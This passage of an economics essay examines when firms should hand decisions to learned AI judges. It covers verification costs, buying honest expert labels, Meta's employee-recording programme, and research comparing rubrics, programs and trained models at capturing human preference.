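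The break-even also helps explain where k falls. Suppose each situation needs its own rule, each rule costs 10,000, and the bank expects 100,000 cases before its rules go out of date. The bank should then codify only the situations that make up more than 0.88% of cases. A learned judge doesn't need a separate rule for each situation, since what it learns from one may carry over to another, so it can take over some of the middle cases that are too rare to codify. But it also has fewer examples of these cases and may make more errors on them, so the bank should measure ε on the cases it plans to hand over.

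### Decisions that people leave to the machine

So far the bank has deliberately chosen who judges. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues showed how a machine can end up in charge without such a choice. They used Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal and real authority. A manager may have the right to overrule a subordinate on everything, but the subordinate in effect decides the matters that the manager has no time to examine. In the 2018 model, the machine takes the subordinate's place.

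The model assumes that people judge less well when they watch more kinds of case. Suppose a loan officer could watch three kinds, and that catching every problem in them would save 100, 60 and 20 a week. The officer catches 90% of problems when watching one kind, 80% when watching two and 60% when watching all three. Watching only the first kind saves 90 a week, watching the first two saves 128 and watching all three saves 108. Adding the third kind would save 12 on those cases but lose 32 on the first two kinds, because the officer would catch fewer problems there. The officer should therefore ignore the third kind. The machine's recommendation then settles every case of that kind, which gives the machine real authority over them.

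Agrawal and colleagues proved that such a cut-off exists, with people watching the cases where their judgment matters most. They also found that the range of cases left to the machine can grow when judgment becomes more important. If the most valuable kind of case became five times as common, the officer would do best to watch only that kind, saving 450 instead of 448. Better prediction can have the same effect if it makes improving judgment in the cases people already watch worth more than watching additional ones.

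A firm deciding whether to install a learned judge should therefore compare it with what its staff actually do. A judge that caught only a third of the problems in the cases the loan officer neglects would save about 7 a week, provided that its false alarms cost nothing. It could be worth having even if it were much worse than the officer at judging those cases, because the officer doesn't examine them.

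Better prediction also changes what people should look for. Suppose a safe loan earns 100, and a risky loan earns 150 in a good state and 0 in an equally likely bad state. A loan officer may notice an opportunity with the customer that raises the 150 to 230, or a hidden cost that lowers it to 70. Without a forecast, the bank makes the safe loan by default. Noticing the opportunity leads it to make the risky loan instead, which adds 15 on average, while noticing the hidden cost changes nothing. If the bank has a forecast of the good state, it makes the risky loan by default. Noticing the opportunity then changes nothing, while noticing the hidden cost leads it back to the safe loan and saves 30. As prediction improves, the officer becomes less useful for finding good deals the bank would have missed and more useful for stopping bad ones.

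People also tend to hand over whole categories of decision, because they cannot see everything that distinguishes one case from another. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how this should affect the machine's design. In one of its examples, people use an agent to book personal travel but never business travel, because the right booking for a business trip depends on rules and plans the agent doesn't know.

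Suppose the two kinds of trip are equally common, and a person's mistakes cause a loss of 4 on each business trip and 10 on each personal one. An agent designed to do well on both loses 6 on each. An agent designed for personal trips loses 2 on those and 18 on business trips. If the agent books every trip, the average loss is 10 with the specialized agent and 6 with the other. But people will book their own business trips and delegate personal ones in either case, so the average loss is 3 with the specialized agent and 5 with the other. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the gap between the best delegate and the most accurate standalone agent can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general. In their simulations, a designer who repeatedly adjusted the agent to the cases in which people used it often came close to the best result but did not always reach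 it.

### Whether better tools favour people or full automation

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues distinguished two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be improved. Payoff judgment, which their earlier papers simply called judgment, is the ability to tell which action is best once the situation is known. In their model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable. They also make payoff judgment more valuable, unless people respond by reducing their effort so much that they succeed less often.

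Full automation requires someone to fix both kinds of judgment in advance. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a machine therefore spots only a fraction of the opportunities that a person would, and acts correctly on only a fraction of those. The loss from missed opportunities grows over time, because each improvement gives the designer a chance to notice another. If γ is the chance of spotting the next improvement, M its net value and δ the discount factor, the whole process is worth

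γM / (1 − δγ).

Suppose a product designer spots the next improvement 80% of the time, and δ is 0.9. Each improvement is worth 100 and takes effort worth 40, so M, the value minus the effort, is 60 and the process is worth 171. A machine that requires no effort finds 90% as many opportunities and gets 90% of the value from each. The automated process is worth 184, so the firm should automate. Now suppose a better design tool halves the designer's effort.

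| | Designer with tool | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 171 | 184 |
| After a better tool halves the designer's effort | 229 | 184 |
| If the machine's two fractions also rise from 90% to 97% | 229 | 250 |

In the second row, better tools can make full automation less attractive because they raise the value of flexible human judgment. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox. Their examples include automated teller machines, which increased retail banking employment, and AT&T, which took nearly a century to fully automate telephone switching. They say automation succeeded early in areas such as financial fraud detection, because detecting fraud needed little judgment and that judgment rarely changed.

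Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reject the second row's assumption that the machine's fractions stay at 90% while the tools improve. They call the machine's disadvantage a retreating frontier. As firms record more of what experts do and what happens as a result, machines learn to spot opportunities and choose actions in situations that previously required a person. The third row shows what happens if they are right. In this example, the machine overtakes the designer again once both fractions exceed about 95%.

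The two papers therefore disagree about whether the technology that makes people more productive also closes the gap between fixed and flexible judgment. The history of cash machines and telephone exchanges is weak evidence because those machines could not learn from the people working alongside them. A machine that learns from reviewers' decisions or ratings can narrow the gap, but Catalini and colleagues assume that it keeps narrowing and don't estimate how fast. The speed probably depends on the work. The gap should close sooner for card payments, where a bank sees millions of decisions and soon learns which payments were fraudulent, than for a strategic choice that a company makes once a decade.

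### What it costs to check the machine

Even if machines acquire judgment, Catalini and colleagues argue, a firm still needs to know whether to trust what they do. A manager who can judge one agent's work may have no time to judge the work of a hundred. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost of verifying the result is

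w × t / S,

where w is the wage of the person who checks it, t is the time before the truth comes out, and S here stands for that person's experience. More experienced people check faster, but if doubling their experience more than doubles their wage, checking becomes more expensive.

A machine may decide cheaply on both the bank's card payments and its business loans. But customers usually report fraudulent payments within weeks, while the bank may not learn for years that it should have refused a loan. Catalini and colleagues put tasks that are cheap to automate and verify in a "Safe Industrial Zone", and those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in a "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect the second group to grow because computing power increases much faster than the time experts have for checking.

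Suppose the learned judge's true error rate is 10%, below the break-even limit of 15%, so that it earns the bank 3.9 more per case than the person did. If checking a case costs 11.4, as much as the person's delay, the bank would do better to leave the decisions to the person than to check every case. It could instead check a sample. A sample of 100 would put the error rate between about 4% and 16%, which doesn't rule out a rate above the limit. A sample of 400 would narrow the range to between about 7% and 13%. It would cost about 4,500, which the bank would recover after roughly 1,200 further cases.

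For business loans, getting an answer from this sample might take years. A bank that expects the machine to do well may sensibly start using it without waiting. If the error rate turns out to be 30%, each case earns 102.5 instead of 113.6, and the bank may not find out for a long time. Catalini and colleagues call such deployment privately rational. It becomes more attractive to the firm when people outside it bear some of the losses.

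However, part of their conclusion is true by definition. They count any checking that a program can do, such as software tests, as execution, so the verification that remains always needs people. Defining judgment as whatever nobody can describe creates the same problem. Verification can still limit how much work a firm safely hands over at a given time, but the definition doesn't show that the limit will last. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing machines could let one expert check more work. They are sceptical about having machines check each other, because the checker may share the blind spots of the machine it checks, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

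### Whether cheaper evaluation leads to more of it

Cheap machine judges might relieve the shortage of checking, but they could also lead firms to check more. The decision model Jev is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who is associated with the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Hill proposed that the same could happen with evaluation. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, apply twenty criteria instead of three, or examine work at every stage instead of only at the end.

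Hill's hypothesis has three conditions. The cost and delay of machine evaluation must fall far enough, firms must have many evaluations that they would like to do but cannot afford, and the other costs of using an evaluation must not dominate. The third could easily fail. Suppose the price of a machine evaluation falls from 8 cents to half a cent, but gathering the evidence and acting on the result still costs another 20 cents. The evaluation is then 16 times cheaper, but the total cost falls only from 28 cents to 20.5, or by about a quarter.

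More evaluation could also mean more work for people. Suppose a bank's staff now review 10% of 100,000 loans, or 10,000 loans. If a machine checks all 100,000 and refers the doubtful ones to staff, they will do 5,000 reviews if it refers 5% and 15,000 if it refers 15%. In this example, the number of human reviews falls only if the machine refers less than the 10% that staff review now. Each review may also take longer, because staff no longer get the easy cases.

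The confidence threshold for referring a case therefore determines how much authority people keep. Lowering it from 90% to 80% leaves more cases to the machine without changing who is formally responsible. Hill suggests studying who sets these thresholds and which cases people no longer see as a result. He presents the rebound as a hypothesis and offers no evidence that it has happened.

### What firms have handed over

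The available surveys suggest that firms had automated parts of many decisions but few decisions entirely. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms were already using AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making, but only one in 50 was fully autonomous. Most of the models had a small impact, for example because they affected few customers. These figures are two years old, but a new edition of the survey is under way, with results expected by the end of the year (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

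Developers of AI agents also relied more on people than on machine judges. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of the teams surveyed had people check their agents' work, 52% used a model as a judge and 39% did both. Every team interviewed that used a model judge also used human reviewers. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and people checked a random sample of the rest. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that teams building products on language models wanted automated evaluation but depended heavily on developers' intuition, users' feedback and experts' assessments.

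Under the 2019 model, a firm should give the machine the situations that nobody can tell apart, on the assumption that thinking about them isn't worthwhile. Sending the least certain cases to experts does the opposite. In practice, an expert can often find out more, for example by phoning the customer or reading a document the machine didn't have, and so improve the prediction as well as judge the payoffs. Leaving these cases to the machine makes more sense when the expert has no more information than it does.

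Programmers have handed over more judgment to agents than most other users have. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of how much freedom people give Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and they gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Anthropic also argued that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

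In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic used a comparison with freelance job postings to estimate that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. How much judgment people handed over with this more valuable work depends on whether they examined the finished program or accepted it because it ran. For many programming tasks, examining the program takes much less effort than writing it.

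## Getting people's judgment into the data

A model that learns human judgment needs examples of it, and these may be hard to get. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues named three obstacles: workers who expect the machine to replace them may sabotage its training, some situations are too rare to provide enough examples, and people may refuse to share private information.

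### Paying for honest labels

Suppose a bank asks a fraud reviewer to label past payments for a machine that may take over the reviewer's job. Over the years the reviewer expects to stay, the job is worth €50,000 more than the best alternative. The machine has a 60% chance of becoming good enough to replace the reviewer if the labels are honest, and a 20% chance if they are careless. Labeling honestly therefore costs the reviewer an expected €20,000 (40% of €50,000), which the bank has to pay back.

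A flat fee won't do this, because the reviewer would collect it for careless labels too. The bank has to pay a bonus that depends on quality. If it catches careless labels only half the time, carelessness puts only half of the bonus at risk, so the bonus has to be €40,000. In general, it must be at least

(q − q′)W / d,

where q and q′ are the chances of replacement with honest and careless labels, W is what the reviewer would lose, and d is the chance that the bank catches careless work. The bonus adds to the set-up cost in the bank's break-even. Since honest labels raise the chance of automation by 40 percentage points, paying €40,000 for them makes sense only if automation would save the bank more than €100,000.

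Honest labels are much cheaper to buy when many people supply them. Suppose 1,000 reviewers at different banks label payments for the same machine, and each would lose €50,000 in earnings if it replaced them. The chance that the machine replaces them all rises evenly with the number of honest reviewers, from 20% if none are honest to 60% if all are. One reviewer's honesty then adds only 0.04 percentage points to that chance, so that reviewer's expected loss is €20. If the buyer can tell honest labels from careless ones, each reviewer gains by accepting a €25 bonus for honesty. But if they all accept, they receive €25,000 between them and lose €20 million in expected earnings. They could avoid this by bargaining together.

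Labour economists study a milder version of the problem, the ratchet effect. A worker on piece rates who can make 12 pieces an hour may make only 10, for fear that next year's rate will assume 12. In both cases, the employer can use what the worker reveals to offer worse terms later. A promise not to do so would solve the problem if workers could rely on it. The promise matters more with a learned judge, because the bank keeps its trained model whatever the reviewer does next, whereas a piece worker can slow down again if the employer breaks the promise.

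Some kinds of data are easier to spoil than others. A reviewer who puts false labels on old payments faces no consequences unless the bank notices. But if the bank trains its machine on the reviewer's actual decisions, spoiling the data means approving frauds and refusing good customers, which could get the reviewer fired. A reviewer who wanted to spoil that data would be safer making good decisions and leaving the reasons for them, such as a phone call from the customer, out of the file.

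Agrawal and colleagues inferred the risk of sabotage from workers' incentives and gave no examples of it. Evidence would be hard to collect because successful sabotage looks like inconsistency or unusual payoffs in the data. A bank could have both staff who expect to lose their jobs and other staff label the same payments, then compare the labels.

### Rare cases and private information

Agrawal and colleagues use a presidential election as their example of a rare event. The winner is hard to predict because elections happen only every four years, but a firm doesn't have to wait for an election to ask its managers what each result would be worth.

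Suppose the bank likewise wants to know how often its reviewers would approve a payment with a 4% chance of fraud from a customer of twenty years. It needs about 400 decisions to estimate this to within five percentage points. If such payments come up ten times a year, collecting that many will take 40 years. The bank could instead invent 400 cases and have its reviewers judge them in an afternoon, so rarity is a bigger obstacle to learning from observed decisions than to learning from ratings. But the reviewers' answers would be weaker evidence than real decisions, because a mistake on an invented case can't lose the bank a customer.

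Privacy is a harder problem to solve. A customer may tell a loan officer about an illness but not want the bank to store the information, so only the officer can take it into account. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expected human judgment to remain important where people refuse to give machines information. The missing cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the customers who refuse are mostly those with something embarrassing to explain, the bank will have little data on how its officers treat such customers.

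### What the machine lets people show

A firm's own system also affects what the firm can learn, because a person's judgment is easiest to see in a log of decisions when it changes the decision. In the previous section's example of safe and risky loans, noticing a hidden cost changes the decision only after a forecast of the good state, which comes up half the time, and noticing an opportunity changes it only when there is no forecast. Suppose loan officers notice an opportunity in 10% of cases and a hidden cost in another 10%.

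| 1,000 cases | Decisions changed by a hidden cost | Decisions changed by an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in every case | 50 | 0 |
| No forecasts | 0 | 100 |
| Forecast in 900 cases | 45 | 10 |

If the bank always provides a forecast, a machine trained on its log would learn about hidden costs and nothing about opportunities.

Agrawal and colleagues suggested that a firm might sometimes withhold predictions to observe this other kind of judgment. With the payoffs in that example, each withheld forecast lowers the average payoff by 25, so collecting the ten examples in the last row lowers the total payoff by 2,500. The firm would lose less by asking officers to write down every opportunity they notice, if they are willing. Agrawal and colleagues also suggested that a machine could offer predictions more often to encourage people to consider alternatives. In their model, a firm whose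 staff are good at spotting hidden costs may prefer more frequent predictions anyway, even if they are less reliable.

The log also lacks officers' judgment on loan cases they have no time to examine. For those cases, it shows only that the bank followed the machine's recommendation. A new model trained on that log would copy the old machine, although the bank might think it was copying the officers.

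### Learning by use and the price of AI

Unlike the people discussed so far, who knew their own payoffs, a user may have to discover theirs by using the AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) argued in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* that the need to encourage this learning limits what an AI provider can charge.

Suppose a provider sells forecasts of which kind of customer a bank is dealing with. The bank can try them for free, but it will make mistakes costing 1,000 while it learns which loan suits each kind. There is a 50% chance it will find that the best loan depends on the kind of customer, in which case each forecast is worth 25. Otherwise it will find that the standard loan is best for everyone, and the forecasts are worthless. The bank expects 200 further cases.

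Once a bank knows that the forecasts are useful, it will pay up to 25 for each. But if the provider announces a price of 25, no bank will spend 1,000 on learning whether they are useful, because the provider would take the whole gain. At a price of 15, a bank that finds the forecasts useful gains 10 on each of 200 cases, or 2,000 in total. The chance of finding them useful is 50%, so the average gain is 1,000, which just covers the cost of learning. The provider therefore can't charge more than 15. The bank also has to believe that the price won't rise after it has spent the 1,000, so a long-term contract could benefit the provider as well. If the contract lets the provider record what its customers decide, a price low enough to attract them also brings in decision data.

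### The market for expert ratings

AI developers can buy judgment from outsiders instead of relying on reluctant employees. Firms such as Mercor, Scale AI and Handshake AI recruit professionals to write questions and grade models' answers, and developers can train reward models on the grades. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports pay rates from Bloomberg, and RTÉ's analysis *Why every click you make at work* gives others.

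| Expert | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Clinician, on Scale AI's Outlier platform | up to $120 | RTÉ |
| Medical fellow, with other firms | up to $450 | RTÉ |
| Lawyer, with other firms | up to $130 | RTÉ |
| Senior executive, with other firms | over $500 | RTÉ |

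Most of these rates are maximums, so they are a poor guide to typical pay. They also don't show that experts charge extra for the risk of being replaced, because lawyers and doctors are expensive to hire for any purpose. The earlier example suggests why experts might charge little for that risk. A lawyer who grades a model's answers is one of many lawyers, so most of any harm to lawyers' earnings falls on the others.

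Many people do this work. According to RTÉ, Outlier has more than 700,000 contributors with master's degrees or doctorates. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network.

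Most of those five million probably do little paid work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by The Information, put Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026 and said that about two-thirds goes to contractors. That is about $410 million, or an average of $82 per person over the six months if the network already had five million people. At $100 an hour, it would pay for 4.1 million hours, about six months of full-time work for 4,000 people.

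Mercor got about 91% of its revenue from companies that build large general-purpose models, but it expects their share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to other businesses. These businesses may be harder to supply. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, given its systems, policies and standards. Freelancers can supply the first kind of knowledge. For example, an experienced fraud reviewer from another bank can say which payments look suspicious, but not how much this bank values a customer of twenty years. Mercor says it works with companies and outside experts to build tests from the companies' workflows. A company still depends on its own staff for what only they know, and their jobs may be at risk.

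Agents can instead practise in simulated software, which some researchers think could replace human feedback for some purposes. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications for this. Simulation can provide more practice, but someone still has to decide which results count as good.

Buying judgment from outsiders doesn't remove the privacy problem either. RTÉ says OpenAI reportedly asked contractors, through Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs. Such files show how people handled actual work, but they may belong to an employer or contain information about its clients, and a contractor may have no right to share them. Collecting sensitive material in one place also increases the damage from a leak. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that Mercor lost its work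 for Meta because of a data breach.

### Recording people at work

An employer can also record its staff as they work, without asking them to label anything. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would do this to train AI. Software on their work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*). At first, employees could not opt out. According to RTÉ, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in the same week, which gave employees reason to think that the AI they were training might replace them.

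More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta began to let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and apply for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Later that month it paused the whole programme because sensitive data had become visible throughout the company, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. A Meta engineer had discovered the problem, and the exposed data included private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. The programme was still suspended two months later.

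It isn't clear how much judgment Meta could have learned from these recordings. Meta said in its announcement that models needed to learn basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, which are ways of carrying out a decision rather than making one. To infer payoffs, Meta would also need to know what information an employee had and which alternatives they considered, and screenshots show only part of this. Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on them.

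The employees objected openly. Some feared that AI trained on the data would replace them, and others worried about exposing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. None of these reports mentions anyone deliberately feeding the software false data. That is weak evidence that nobody did, since anyone who did would have had good reason to keep quiet. RTÉ's analysis cites research on platform workers, such as delivery riders, whose resistance to monitoring often moves out of the employer's sight, but it gives no examples of workers spoiling training data.

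European employees have more legal protection. RTÉ explains that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) entitles workers in Ireland to know what data their employer collects about them, why, and for how long. Each worker can demand this information, and unions can raise monitoring when they consult with the employer. After parallel complaints from unions in four other countries, France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for an excessively intrusive monitoring system.

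RTÉ's analysis also argues that a tool like Meta's would clearly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which would require the employer to assess the risks and notify workers. This is less certain than RTÉ suggests, because the category it cites covers monitoring of workers' performance, while Meta said it was collecting recordings to train models. A right to know what an employer has recorded also doesn't give workers a share of the money earned from a model trained on the recordings.

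Meta has indicated that the programme would be optional if it returned. The programme would then record only volunteers, and employees who handle sensitive matters or fear for their jobs are probably the least likely to volunteer.

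## What learned judgment leaves out

A bank whose reviewers honestly label thousands of payments has a record of their decisions and the contents of the files, but that record may still leave out part of their judgment. Reviewers may know things that aren't in the files, or have reasons they can't put into words. They will also face cases unlike any in the record.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called what we cannot tell tacit knowledge. A rubric cannot contain tacit knowledge, but a learned judge might pick it up from people's decisions, because nobody has to state it. Comparing the learned judge with the rubric gives an estimate of what people lose by writing their judgment down.

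### Programs, rubrics and decisions

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts. The texts come from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments are existing records of what happened to each text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many people upvoted a joke. Most are votes, likes and similar totals, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

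The researchers defined 42 tasks, each of which is to predict which texts people favoured. They built three models for a task:

- The first uses only programs. For a proposed change to some code, a program can count how many failing tests now pass.
- The second adds rubric criteria scored by a language model, such as whether the change does only one thing. The researchers found criteria by showing language models examples of favoured and unfavoured texts, and by drawing on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics and professional guidance.
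- The third, which they call the full model, is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and the decisions. One version also sees the criterion scores, and the study uses whichever version does better.

A model's AUC is how often it scores a text that people favoured above one that they didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. In predicting upvotes on short stories in a Reddit forum, programs reached an AUC of 0.609, programs and rubrics together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. After subtracting 0.5 from each, programs captured 37% of what the full model could predict, and adding rubrics raised this to 57%. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap, the part that the full model learned from decisions but the programs and rubrics did not express. The 20 points that rubrics added are the verifiability gap, the part that people can put into words but a program can't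 check.

The study has results from a full model for 28 of the tasks. The table gives each field's median share across those tasks.

| Field | Programs alone | Programs and rubrics | Range across tasks, with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 61% | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 55% | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 65% | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 30% | 85% | 68–96% |
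| Creative writing | 38% | 66% | 27–100% |
| Peer review | 36% (two tasks) | 61% | 58–64% |

Even in mathematics, programs miss much of what people reward. On a question-and-answer site, checks of whether an answer was correct hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept (AUC of at most 0.55).

Spangher and colleagues group humour with creative writing and peer review as fields where only 61–85% of preference can be put into words. Humour's median of 85% is at the top of that range, which is consistent with their also calling it highly articulable. They report the programs' share as 30% of everything the full model can predict and 34% of what the rubrics capture. The highest figure for any humour task, 96% for jokes that moderators removed, is unstable, because leaving out one of 55 time periods changes the rubric model's AUC by 0.187.

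The 85% may also overstate how well anyone can explain a joke. One of the best criteria for predicting upvotes was misdirection, which does help explain how jokes work. But another was "virality/shareability", and asking the language model about that is close to asking it to guess how many upvotes the joke got.

### Where the gaps come from

The gaps were smallest where editors or judges picked a few winners and largest where crowds voted. In creative writing, an annual list of the best very short stories had no gap, compared with 43% for upvotes. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a rank correlation of 0.46). This fits a theory by the sociologist Harry Collins that groups hold some knowledge collectively, in norms that change too often for anyone to write them down. But crowds differ from editors in more than number, so the correlation adds little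 to the first finding.

Two people read texts that the full model rated highly and the rubric model did not, and described what those texts had in common. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist, or novelty. Novelty depends on what others have written. The full model was trained on thousands of other texts from the same field, while the language model that applies the rubric is given one text at a time.

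The researchers tested this explanation by giving the rubric model the outcomes of the most similar texts. This raised its AUC for predicting which papers would be cited most from 0.627 to 0.746, closing 46% of the gap without adding any criteria. It did not improve predictions about jokes. So at least some of what looks like unstated taste in peer review may be knowledge of how similar papers fared.

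### Choosing by the rubric

A rubric that leaves something out will sometimes pick the wrong text. Spangher and colleagues looked at 16 tasks in which people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to the same question. In 13 of them, the full model's first choice was one that people had chosen more often than the rubric model's was. The difference was largest for citations, at 17 percentage points. When the two models disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

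They also looked for a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. They had language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added human ones, and ranked them all with both models. On average, the full model's top-ranked response came at the 70th percentile of the rubric model's ranking, while the rubric model's came only at the 60th percentile of the full model's, not far above the 50th expected from a random choice. Selecting by the stated criteria therefore gave up more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model gave up on the criteria, probably because the full model had also learned most of what the criteria measure.

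In one case, the rubric model and the full model each ranked 22 stories about a necromancer. The rubric model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it got full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth.

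This evidence about training is only suggestive. The researchers did not train a language model on the criteria to see whether its writing got worse, and no human judged the generated texts, so both models may have been wrong about them.

### How far to trust the gaps

An automated search for better rubrics didn't close the gaps, and neither did better prompts or stronger judges. For the story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. But no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert might have thought of something the search missed.

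The full model may also have learned features unrelated to quality, such as the length of a text or when someone posted it. When Spangher and colleagues removed everything that 70 such features could predict, the model's AUC for story upvotes fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the rubrics. Of the 13 tasks they tested this way, the full model stayed ahead of the rubrics in only three, and in one of those the lead was within the noise. They consider the other ten inconclusive because the correction also removes real quality; a longer story, for example, may be better partly because it is longer. The evidence that the full model outperforms the rubrics is therefore strongest for story upvotes and citations, and much weaker for coding and mathematics, where the gaps are small.

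The largest gap in the study arose mostly because moderators' standards differed from forum to forum, not because the standards couldn't be put into words. Across four forums about books and stories, rubrics captured only 27% of what the full model could predict about which posts moderators would remove. When the researchers fitted the rubric model to each forum separately, its AUC rose from 0.606 to between 0.696 and 0.837, and most of the gap closed.

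Spangher and colleagues ruled out several explanations other than tacit knowledge and call what remains a gap. They do not claim to have shown that the gaps are tacit knowledge.

The study also can't show what both the rubrics and the full model miss, because it counts whatever the full model can predict as 100%. The rubrics' 85% share for humour is therefore a share of what the full model can predict, not of everything that makes people laugh. For peer review, there is some evidence of how much both miss. The researchers split each paper's reviewers into two random halves and found that the scores from one half predicted whether the conference accepted the paper with an AUC of 0.881. The full model, which had only the text, reached 0.777. Measured against the reviewers, the rubrics' share falls from 61% to about 44%. But the reviewers have an advantage in this comparison, because the people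 who make the final decision read their scores.

### Facts that only people see

Some decisions depend on things that aren't in the text at all. Spangher and colleagues compared 36 sketches that the television show *Saturday Night Live* broadcast with 36 that it cut after the dress rehearsal. None of their models could tell them apart from the scripts, presumably because the decision depended on how the performance went. (With only 72 sketches, they could have missed a modest signal.)

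A firm can test whether its experts know something that its data don't contain, if it eventually learns the outcomes. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) ran this test using data on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors deciding whether to admit such patients or send them home can use a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more dangerous. Their use may not be recorded in the patient's records either.

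On accuracy alone, the doctors looked replaceable. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and missed almost as few serious cases as the doctors did.

The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of 1,000 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had needed hospital care. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have admitted the right patient in about half of these 44 pairs, but they did so in 42. They must have used other information, so no algorithm limited to the nine facts could fully replace them.

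Admission could affect the outcome, which is a weakness. A patient counted as needing hospital care if they had urgent treatment there, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. A patient sent home and then treated at an unrelated hospital might not have counted. However, specialists, rather than the admitting doctors, usually decided on urgent treatment, which reduces the problem.

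### Patients that no model can tell apart

Exact matches become rare as the number of recorded facts grows. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore group patients who look the same to a whole class of models, even if their records differ. Let X be a patient's recorded facts and Y the outcome, 1 for a patient who needed hospital care and 0 otherwise. A group is indistinguishable if, within it,

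|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the class.

The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, none of the models' predictions has more than a weak relation to who needs hospital care. If the doctor's decision Ŷ does, the doctor is adding something. The researchers proved that predicting the outcome from the doctor's decision within the group then beats every model in the class. The average squared error is lower by at least

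4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 patients, 50 of whom need hospital care. A doctor admits 50 patients, including 40 who need it. The model's best prediction is a 50% chance of needing care for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. The covariance between decision and outcome is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so using the doctor's decisions should lower the error by at least 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. Predicting an 80% chance for admitted patients and a 20% chance for the others lowers it by exactly that amount, to 0.16.

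Alur and colleagues applied this to the same emergency patients, using decision trees with at most three successive splits as their class of models. The trees sorted more than 5,000 possible combinations of facts into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still contained information that the trees could not extract, most of all in one group. But using the decisions in all seven groups reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

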